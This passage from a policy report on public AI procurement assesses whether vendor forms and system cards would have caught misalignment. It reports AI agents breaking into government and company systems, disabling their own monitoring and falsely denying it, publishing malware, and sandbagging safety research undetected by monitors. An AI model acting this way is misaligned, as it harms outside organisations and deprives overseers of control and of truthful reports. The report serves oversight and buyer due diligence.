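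OpenAI changed the Astra card three times in its first month. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart. On 22 September it corrected some health results and added results for updated alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra. These revisions are welcome, but a reseller that saved the card on launch day would be sending buyers a version without them.

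Models change quickly too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini-family cards published or updated between February and early November 2026. The dates for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash all fall within about six weeks. In a six-month procurement, a buyer could easily read one model's card at the start and receive a different model at the end.

A card may also miss a problem because the relevant test doesn't exist yet. Cheng found that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but the benchmark that measures this came out after the model did. An office that still used Gemini 3.1 Pro would need the newer result, which isn't in the launch documents.

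Later tests can change what a buyer knows about a model. OpenAI found that Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when researchers presented them as safety research instead of work on AI capabilities, according to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written digest. The model invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions, and monitors of its reasoning didn't detect this. The September card's overview had warned that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, but it didn't mention the gap on safety research.

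### Models with published weights

Some developers release a model's weights so that anyone can run it, and their safety documents can be much thinner. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers' leading models. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Claude 4 Opus, in a high level of detail, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1, whose weights are public. The comparison is old and covers dangerous abilities rather than misalignment, but it shows how little a buyer could sometimes get from the developer.

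Published weights let outsiders do some of the safety testing. For example, researchers outside the company that made DeepSeek V4 Pro studied the model's false reports. An agency that runs such a model itself can also keep the exact version it tested and give auditors the deep access that Taylor and colleagues' team needed to retrain models suspected of sandbagging. This helps only if the agency has skilled auditors. A small city would probably learn more from a good card for a closed model than from weights it can't examine.

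### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of this reporting mandatory. Its strictest rules require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A buyer can therefore trust these reports somewhat more than a sales brochure.

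SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that lied to a tax authority about unopened invoices would almost certainly not meet that definition. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so an agency using the same model might never learn about an incident unless its contract required the vendor to report it to the agency.

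New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks, including loss of control, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A ministry can't count on seeing the full report, though it could ask the developer for a copy in confidence.

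These rules mainly cover disasters. Apollo Research points out that loss of control appears in SB 53, the EU code and some developers' system cards, although policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of the term. Its report *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the US government's threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The benefits model that wrongly refuses complicated claims would be a deviation, and it could hurt thousands of people without triggering a report under any of these rules.

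### How much developers disclose overall

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Of these, training data matters most for spotting goal misgeneralization.

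IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Like the rubric that Kuehnert and colleagues applied to FactSheets, the index measures disclosure, so IBM's score isn't evidence that its models are better aligned. But an agency can infer from a low score how much testing it may have to do itself. xAI makes Grok, one of the four models that GSA offers to federal agencies on its purchasing page.

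## Whether the forms would have caught the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents did serious things that their developers hadn't intended. These incidents allow a rough test of whether a public buyer with every form filled in would have seen the risk beforehand, and whether any rule would have forced the developer to report the incident afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three sets of incidents in enough detail for this test.

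### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an agent how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent was an internal test model without the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. It couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies without permission that month. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four. The break-in counts as misalignment because OpenAI never intended the agent to break into anything, even to answer its question.

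Documents tabled in parliament show who knew about the breach and when, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

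No Australian agency had bought this agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that OpenAI was using it for internal training and evaluation. Services Australia, the victim, describes its own AI tools in *How we use Artificial Intelligence*, including software that finds themes in staff surveys. Even a perfect account of those tools would not have mentioned another organisation's agent.

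### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system at OpenAI switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI described the cases publicly on 20 October. It suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

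The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Both agents were coding for OpenAI itself, so no government was the customer. But government agencies can buy OpenAI's models, and a department's coding agent could misread an instruction in the same way. A true answer on a form can also quickly become false. If OpenAI had written on 2 October that its security team received automatic alerts about this system, the answer would have been true only until the next day, when an agent turned those alerts off.

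### Claude models in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

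According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found three of the incidents on 24 July, a day after it began reviewing its records. The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic began trying to notify the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

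No government had bought the systems in these tests. Some of the models were or later became commercial products, but all of them ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds at release. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. An agency using the released version therefore faced a lower risk of similar incidents, though its vendor's model had still acted recklessly in testing.

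### What a completed form would have contained

The ATRS and the AIA would probably not have helped catch the incidents, even if a government had been using these agents, because neither normally covers internal research and coding.

The FactSheet has a more promising field for the conditions under which a model performs poorly. A vendor could have written there that its agent may exceed its authority when it can't finish a task, but only if the vendor already knew this. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and the company had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. If a buyer had asked in early July whether Claude had ever broken into a real system, Anthropic would presumably have answered no in good faith, although Claude had already done so at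 least twice.

The system cards that agencies must request under M-26-04 would have contained partial warnings. Before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, its cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour. Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for user credentials, and Fable 5 had persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. An official who read both passages would have had good reason to limit an agent's permissions, though neither passage suggested that a Claude model might attack real companies for hours.

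An agency that requested documents about Astra in September would have read in OpenAI's safety overview that the model was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" than its predecessor. In Astra's card, OpenAI also warned that the model was harder to monitor and acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited what its alignment tests could show. These warnings were relevant to the October cases, but they concerned what Astra wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in tests. An official would still have had to guess that an agent might remove a monitor during routine work.

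Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained and tested two versions, one with early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its task. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. None of the forms has a field for alignment training that a developer tried and dropped. M-26-04's optional questions about training come closest, but they are about factual accuracy and bias. Even if a form had included such a field, a buyer would have read that the difference was small.

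| Incident | Was a government the customer? | Best warning from a form | Notice required by a procurement rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | No | None, since the agent was an unreleased test model | None |
| Weakened monitoring | No, but agencies can buy OpenAI's models | Partial: Astra's system card, requested under M-26-04 | None; GSA's clause might cover a similar case in an agency |
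| Claude's four test incidents | No | Partial: milder behaviour in Anthropic's system cards, requested under M-26-04 | None |

GSA's clause wasn't yet in force, but it might have helped more if a federal agency had been using these agents. Activity records under the clause could have shown that an agent had removed a monitor, even while the agent denied it. The agency could also have run its own tests on the agent.

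The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did discover similar behaviour by testing. It ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5, and in nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. However, the tests affected outsiders because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which is no longer its standard practice. An ordinary purchasing office would struggle to run such tests safely.

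Anthropic has since built tests with tasks that a model can't complete within the rules. On such software and data tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. A buyer could learn a lot from results like these and can now ask for them by name, but couldn't have done so before the incidents because the tests didn't exist.

### How long Australia would have waited under other rules

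Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to discover and record the incident, and another 29 to notify Australia by email. Rules that require notice within a fixed time of discovery could have shortened only the second period.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if counted from 12 August | Would it have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
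| GSA clause, material violation | 72 hours | 15 August | No; it covers US federal contracts and began in October |
| GSA clause, weaker guardrails | 7 days | 19 August | No, for the same reasons |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not; the breach was far from a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No; it takes effect in January 2027 |

Even a 72-hour deadline would have left Australia uninformed for 58 days. To shorten the wait further, OpenAI would have had to notice the breach sooner, which depends on how closely it monitors its training and test runs. Of these laws and clauses, only SB 53 was in force at the time, and a report under it would have gone to California's emergency services office instead of Services Australia.

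According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Waiting may not have made the account much more accurate. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the model had stolen some.

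Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after it identified the first three incidents, but its early explanation also needed correcting. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A quick notice followed by corrections seems better than a long wait, because an organisation can start repairs without knowing why an agent entered its systems.

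A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either. Services Australia must report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but an audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. By that standard, OpenAI's 29 days weren't unusually slow.

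Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). This reporting duty suits the Medicare case better than a procurement clause would, because it wouldn't depend on the victim being a customer. A government could also contractually require a developer to report any unauthorised access to government systems, including access by models the government hasn't bought.

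### Hindsight and the cases nobody reported

Once an incident is known, it is easy to find a field where a warning would have fitted. In May, few officials would have thought to check the FactSheet's question about poor conditions for a warning that an agent breaks into websites when it can't find an answer, though that now looks like the obvious place for one. The passages about recklessness in Anthropic's system cards also stand out much more to a reader who knows what Mythos 5 went on to do.

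The cases are very few and come from only two developers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are hardly independent. In the summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was real. The October cases add evidence, but nobody can estimate from them how often a government's agents would misbehave.

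The public knows about these incidents mainly because the developers searched their records and published what they found, so a developer that searched less thoroughly could look safer.

The forms' successes are even harder to see. If an official reads a system card and decides not to give an agent access to payments, no incident follows and nobody counts the decision as a success. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the forms. It is also unreasonable to expect a purchasing form to cover a system that no government had purchased.

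A defender of the forms could add, with good reason, that their purpose is to make officials prepare, and that no questionnaire could predict a particular event. An official who has to write down who would respond to an incident may discover that nobody would, and fix it. In the Medicare case, a direct contact for urgent warnings and a rule about whom to tell next could have saved Australia several days, whatever had caused the breach. An agency that had considered how its monitoring might fail could set up an alarm for when the usual signals stop arriving. This could work even if nobody understood why an agent had switched them off.

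Officials can describe an arrangement without checking whether it works. Services Australia had a way to receive warnings from outsiders, and the answer "we check the inbox every day" would have looked adequate on a form.

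## Which questions reveal risk and which are box-ticking

Services Australia could have given a much more useful answer if asked, "How long did the last urgent warning take to reach someone who could act on it?" Staff would have had to look up a real case or run a drill, and either might have exposed the delay before OpenAI's email arrived.

The same kind of change would improve many questions on the standard forms. An answer helps reveal misalignment if the respondent knows the fact, has a reason to report it, can back it up, and would probably answer differently about an aligned system. The table applies these four conditions to twelve real questions. "Diagnostic" means a question meets all four conditions as written. "With a follow-up" means it could meet them if the buyer also requested figures or documents.

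The verdicts are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some. Nobody seems to have put these questions to vendors of systems known to be misaligned and compared the answers. The FactSheet wording comes from the GovAI Coalition, and the AIA wording comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Most of the typical answers come from completed forms, and the rest are guesses at what a respondent would write.

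| Risk | Question and form | Typical answer | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal misgeneralization | "Under what conditions has the system been tested?" (FactSheet) | "Internal" or "proprietary" data | With a follow-up | Results for each kind of case could expose a learned shortcut |
| Goal misgeneralization | "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" (FactSheet) | It depends on the use | With a follow-up | Vendors gain little by volunteering failures |
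| Goal misgeneralization | Is the data "representative of the clients being served"? (AIA) | Probably yes | With a follow-up | Representative data can contain very few unusual cases |
| Goal misgeneralization | Trade-offs "between client interests and program objectives" (AIA) | "No trade-offs" | Box-ticking | A department can deny them without evidence |
| Oversight gap | Human decisions and review (ATRS) | Trained staff review the output | Box-ticking | Nearly every office can say this |
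| Oversight gap | Can outputs "be overwritten by a human"? (FactSheet) | Yes | Box-ticking | Staff may be able to overrule a system but never do it |
| Oversight gap | Is there a process to log overrides? (AIA) | Yes | With a follow-up | The log would show how often staff overrule the system |
| Oversight gap | Is there "a mechanism to capture feedback by users"? (AIA) | Yes or no | Diagnostic | The department knows, and its staff can check |
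| Deception risk | Has anyone studied "bias, accuracy, or disparate impact"? (FactSheet) | No formal study, or results on request | With a follow-up | It covers methods and results, but not honesty |
| Deception risk | "Model, system, and/or data cards" (OMB's M-26-04) | The developer's public card | With a follow-up | Some cards include deception tests and others don't |
| Deception risk | Can the system "produce reasons for its decisions"? (AIA) | Yes, for a language model | Box-ticking | A deceptive model can write convincing reasons too |
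| Deception risk | Risks and mitigations (ATRS) | Privacy, hallucination, bias | Box-ticking | Officials have to think of deception themselves |

One might expect the forms to do best on oversight gaps, because the office using a system controls most of the facts, and worst on deception, because often only the developer has tested for it. The table supports the second expectation. None of the four questions under deception risk mentions deception, and the two useful ones are listed there because a buyer could adapt them.

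The first expectation is only half right. Oversight has the only question that works as written. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "no" to it, so a reader learns that staff who notice a strange pattern in the closed claims have no set way to report it. A department whose score was close to the next impact level might be more tempted to answer "yes". But oversight also has two box-ticking questions, and they cover the most important facts: whether a person reviews the output and whether anyone can overrule it.

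Procurement questions cover goal misgeneralization better than one might expect. Buyers already ask about test conditions and data because they worry about accuracy and bias, so they often need to add only one request to learn about this risk too. A different set of twelve questions would give different counts.

### Asking for results on unusual cases

One vendor in Kuehnert and colleagues' study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Even a more precise overall figure can hide the fault a buyer is looking for. Suppose two vendors each test a benefits model on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are complicated.

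| | Simple claims correct (of 900) | Complicated claims correct (of 100) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if half of all claims become complicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor A | 855 | 95 | 95% | 95% |
| Vendor B | 900 | 50 | 95% | 75% |

Both vendors could truthfully write that they tested on 1,000 real claims and got 95% right. The benefits office would learn more by asking, "For each kind of claim on our list, how many did you test, and how many did the system get right?" Its caseworkers need no machine learning expertise to write the list, because they already know which claims are difficult. The list might include claims from people with several past employers or people who recently moved from another country.

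This version comes close to meeting all four conditions. Vendor B can find the answer by running its own product, even if another company trained the underlying model. If the office counts a missing figure against a vendor, Vendor B also has a reason to supply it. The office can check the answer by running a sample of claims itself, and the two vendors' answers would differ sharply.

A score of 50% on complicated claims doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong goal, because these claims are hard to decide. The office should read the 50 wrong decisions. If nearly all of them are quick refusals, the model may have learned to close cases. If the model wrongly approved about as many claims as it wrongly refused, ordinary error is more likely.

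The method covers only the kinds of claim that somebody thought to list. When the eligibility rules change, the caseworkers need to update the list and the office needs to ask again.

Buyers can also ask about the shortcut directly. Canada's question about trade-offs is a reasonable attempt, but Employment and Social Development Canada answered, "No trade-offs." Elsewhere on the same form, it described a worst case in which the model closes the claim of someone who is owed more money, which is a trade-off between clearing the backlog and paying people correctly. It would be harder to dismiss the question "Which targets could the system meet by doing the job badly?" For the benefits office, the answer is the number of cases closed.

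This matters because buyers often pay for results. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a short guide from a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, recommends buying outcomes, such as a 40% cut in documentation time, instead of features. That is sensible advice for avoiding software nobody uses, but the benefits model would easily meet a target for saving time, so the contract should pair any such target with a limit on wrongful refusals.

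### Replacing "Is there a human in the loop?"

Almost every public body can say that a person reviews its AI system's output. In a press release about a batch of ATRS records, the UK government said the records show how trained staff "remain behind the ultimate decision-making process" whenever civil servants use a tool to make quicker decisions. If every record has the same answer, a reader can't use it to tell good supervision from bad.

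UK departments also have a legal reason to give that answer. *Humans in the Lead*, by LOTI, a technology body for London's local councils, explains that data protection law restricts "solely automated" decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, and that human review helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. A 2025 law is relaxing some of the restrictions, which may weaken this incentive.

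A human reviewer may add very little, even when a questionnaire truthfully records that there is one. Computer Weekly describes a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to match medical profiles with claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. A member of staff reviews each case before deciding it. The department acknowledges in its own risk assessment that this review could become less meaningful if staff simply accept the tool's suggestion.

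Three questions would reveal much more:

1. How many outputs does each reviewer see per hour?
2. How often do reviewers overrule the system?
3. Who can stop the system, and how long did it take the last time they tried?

A reviewer who sees 60 benefit decisions an hour has one minute for each, which isn't enough to read a complicated file. The ATRS sometimes contains enough information for a rough estimate of how much time reviewers have. For example, the Public Sector Fraud Authority has a tool that uses GPT-5.2 to draft fraud risk assessments. The only detail in the field on human review is that a qualified assessor will evaluate the draft. But the field on scale of use lists 143 users and up to 1,000 assessments a year, or about seven per user. If most of those users review drafts, they probably have time to review them properly.

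The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a low rate could mean that the system is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it. The office also needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong, which it can get by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. Suppose the system gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong and reviewers overrule it on 10. Even if all 10 overrides are correct, 90 wrong decisions get through.

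Canada's newer wording moves slightly in this direction. Employment and Social Development Canada completed an older version of the AIA, which had separate questions on whether staff could override the system and whether the department logged overrides. The 2025 version keeps only the second of these and adds a question on whether the department has trained staff to recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too easily. Training is worth having, but a reader can't tell from a "yes" whether it worked. A better check would be to add 20 claims with known errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

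The time it takes to stop a system matters most for agents. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and staff need three hours to find someone with the authority and password to stop it, the agent takes another 600 actions, compared with 20 if they need six minutes. The office should report the result of a drill, because a written plan may name someone who has since left.

Some offices won't have any of these numbers. That is also useful to know, because an office that doesn't know how often its reviewers overrule the system isn't checking whether the review works.

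### Asking whether an agent reports its work accurately

Adding "Does your model deceive its users?" to a form wouldn't help. Every vendor would answer no, and most would believe it.

The question about independent studies in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet is a better starting point. It asks vendors to include the methodology and results, and to say whether the agency can review the study. A buyer only needs to change what the study is about. The tax authority could write, "In tests where the agent couldn't finish its task, how often did its final report say so? Attach the tasks, the number of runs and every report."

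A vendor could run this test without access to the underlying model. It would give the agent 300 invoices, 20 of them in damaged files that won't open, and check whether the agent's report mentions the 20. If one product discloses the damaged files in 49 of 50 runs and another in 30, the tax authority has a good reason to prefer the first. It doesn't have to decide whether the second agent meant to deceive anyone, because an official who relies on a false report has the same problem either way.

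An agent with evaluation awareness might recognise the damaged files as a test. The vendor can reduce this risk by using files that failed to open in real work. It also helps to compare the agent's reports with its log after deployment, when the work is real and the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

That check depends on the log being complete, so a buyer should also ask, "Can the agent edit the log or switch it off?" OpenAI's two agents in October show why. The vendor can look up the agent's permissions to answer, and the tax authority's IT staff can confirm the answer by trying to change the log from the agent's account. Few questions about deception risk meet all four conditions so easily.

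These questions cover only false reports about work. They wouldn't reveal a model that sabotages a particular kind of project or favours a foreign government. A buyer needs the developer's own tests or an outside audit to detect those problems.

Most of the other questions in the first table would also improve with small changes. The numbers below are only suggestions.

| Current question | Better wording | Answer that needs a closer look |
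| --- | --- | --- |
| When does the model perform poorly? | What were the five most serious mistakes in testing or use, and what did they have in common? | "None" |
| Is the data representative? | Which kinds of case made up less than 1% of the training or test data? | The vendor doesn't know |
| Is there a process to log overrides? | How many overrides were there in the last three months, by type of case? | Almost none |
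| Can the system produce reasons? | In a sample of 50 cases, how often did the file support the stated reason? | Nobody has compared them |
| Can you supply a model card? | Which exact model and version does the product use, and what have you changed since the developer tested it? | "A large language model" |
| What are the risks? | What could the system do that staff wouldn't notice for a week? | "Nothing" |

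An answer in the last column is a reason to talk to the vendor rather than reject it. One vendor in Kuehnert and colleagues' study wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". The researchers read this as an invitation for the agency to describe its plans so that the vendor could say more.

### What other buyers ask

Other public bodies have published lists with some better wording, particularly on evidence and on what an agent can do. The Australian Government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, published in July 2026, seems to be mainly for businesses, but a public buyer could use most of it. For each topic, it covers what to ask, what a good answer contains and what to get in writing. On testing, it advises buyers to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances."

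The Australian list also has a good question about how the supplier detects "when performance degrades or behaviour changes over time". The part about behaviour matters because a model can keep its accuracy score while it starts to handle one kind of case differently. Another question is whether someone can pause, override or switch off the system. Most suppliers would say yes, but the guide also tells buyers to record who can shut it down. It would also help to record how long a shutdown takes.

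*Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), from GovRAMP, a US organisation that assesses the security of cloud products for state and local governments, deals more directly with agents. It suggests asking whether the AI only reads and summarises or can "execute actions, change configurations, and make decisions". The answers would differ a lot between products, and a buyer can check them against the account's permissions. They show how much harm an agent could do if it were misaligned, but not whether it is misaligned.

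GovRAMP also suggests asking whether the AI needs human confirmation before "consequential actions". The buyer should first define those actions, such as sending a payment, deleting a record or changing a security setting, so that the vendor doesn't decide what counts. The number of confirmation requests also matters, because someone who has to approve 200 a day may stop reading them.

GovRAMP recommends asking vendors for documents they may already have instead of sending them another form. This saves work, and a developer's system card may contain more about deception than a vendor would write on a questionnaire. But the documents on GovRAMP's list vary in value. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a company could earn one and still sell a misaligned model. The list also includes the GovAI Coalition's vendor template, which has all the weaknesses of the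 FactSheets in Kuehnert and colleagues' study. GovRAMP's advice to bring in an engineer who knows how the product works, not just a sales contact, may be more useful than any of the documents.

The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* is the most detailed of these lists. The agency fills it in using what the vendor supplies. For each document, officials record separately whether the vendor provided it and whether it is adequate, so a broken link or an empty brochure shouldn't count as a good answer. They also record the name, provider and version of any foundation model in the product.

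Virginia's best question is about who has validated the vendor's performance figures. One possible answer is "No - relying on vendor claims". An official who ticks that box has identified a gap that most forms would leave hidden. The state also wants contracts to include a right to test the system independently.

Virginia is weaker on misalignment itself. Officials rate eight kinds of risk, including bias, security, copyright and misuse of data, but none covers agents, deception or loss of control. For monitoring of "anomalous behavior", they can record only whether the vendor does it, how often, and whether this is adequate. The state also prohibits using unexplainable "black box" systems for decisions, but its list of explanation methods includes "Natural language explanations", so the benefits model's fluent refusal letters might help it pass.

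The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* mostly contains questions for the buyer's own staff, such as what a "good enough" response looks like, what happens after an accident, and how the organisation will log inputs and outputs. These questions help find oversight gaps because the people answering can also fix them. An especially good suggestion in the group's shorter guide is to ask vendors to show the product at work in a similar state agency instead of in a demo. For goal misgeneralization, "similar" should mean an agency with the same kinds of cases, not just the same size of budget.

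None of these lists has a question about deception, although officials elsewhere in government have described the risk. US federal guidance on AI agents covers systems that take shortcuts their developers didn't intend and systems that use deception to get good results, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*. A procurement team could turn this into a question such as "When the agent met an obstacle in testing, did it ever use access it hadn't been given?", to which OpenAI and Anthropic would both eventually have had to answer yes in 2026.

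### Objections to harder questions

Small vendors may not be able to afford this much testing. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor representatives, eight of whom worked for organisations with 50 people or fewer, including one who worked alone. Small companies were especially worried about disclosure, because many have no legal team to advise them. If buyers demand long reports, they could end up with only the largest suppliers.

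Buyers can reduce the burden by asking fewer questions and matching them to what the system can do. A tool that only suggests meeting times doesn't need a deception test, while an agent that sends payments does. Agencies can also share answers. If a set of tests takes a vendor 40 hours, separate versions for 50 cities would take 2,000 hours, while a common set would take 40. Most of the vendors in the study supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help them stand out from competitors. Vendors would still have some work to do, and a city that wants a small local supplier may have to run some of the tests itself.

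Another objection is that vendors will learn to write answers that fit the questions. This has already happened with "human in the loop", and it could happen with numbers too. If buyers reward a high override rate, a manager could tell reviewers to overrule 5% of decisions, right or wrong. Vendors could also train a model on a published test until it passes.

Buyers can publish the kind of test they will use but keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. Planted errors are harder to game than an override rate because reviewers don't know which cases contain them. This secrecy is in some tension with public transparency, which *AI Procurement Checklists* argues is necessary because even a very good expert may miss errors that outsiders could catch. An agency could satisfy both aims by publishing the results immediately and the test cases once it stops using them.

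Many buyers also can't judge a technical answer. According to *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), governments will almost certainly need outside experts to complete such checklists properly, but officials face pressure to avoid the extra work. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on security and management certificates such as SOC II or ISO because no comparable certificates exist for how a model behaves.

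This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. An official without a computer science degree can see that one minute is too short to review a complicated claim, or that a report of 300 checked invoices doesn't match a log of 280. Deciding what result would be acceptable before reading any bids also helps, as the Open Contracting Partnership recommends. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experiences as buyers, so a city could ask another city whether a vendor's claims held up. But few procurement offices could judge a sabotage audit, even with a good guide.

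### Testing models once for every buyer

That difficulty is the best argument for having national bodies test models on behalf of all public buyers. The obvious candidates are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Many government products run on a small number of models, so it makes little sense for hundreds of offices to investigate each one separately. The auditors in the UK institute's sandbagging study spent 160 person-hours on their first attempt to examine five models. If 100 agencies each did the same work, they would spend 16,000 person-hours, and most couldn't find people with the skills.

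A national body may also be able to do things a vendor's customer usually can't, such as negotiate deeper access to a model, keep its test cases secret and compare several developers' models under the same conditions. The UK institute's hacking exercise, for example, exposed behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 that no purchasing form would have revealed. For detecting deception, such testing seems much better than adding another field to every vendor's form.

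Central testing has its own weakness, because if a national body misses a fault, every buyer that relies on it misses the fault too. If the UK and US bodies each ran a test that missed 30% of problem systems, and their mistakes were independent, only 9% of those systems would get past both. In practice, the bodies might use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes, but two separate tests would still be safer than one.

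Each new version also has to be tested, because a result for one version may not apply to the next. Developers can fit their models to a well-known national test as easily as to a questionnaire. If results are kept confidential from a city, it can't use them to decide what to buy.

A national body tests the model but not the office that uses it, so it won't know that a contractor's prompt contains ten examples of quick settlements, that a reviewer sees 60 claims an hour, or that an agent can edit its own log. These facts differ from one office to the next, and the office or its vendor can find them out fairly easily.

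So central testing could replace the questions whose answers buyers are least able to judge, but not the ones about their own cases and staff. For the model, a form could then ask for the exact version, the national body's report on that version, and a list of the vendor's changes since then.
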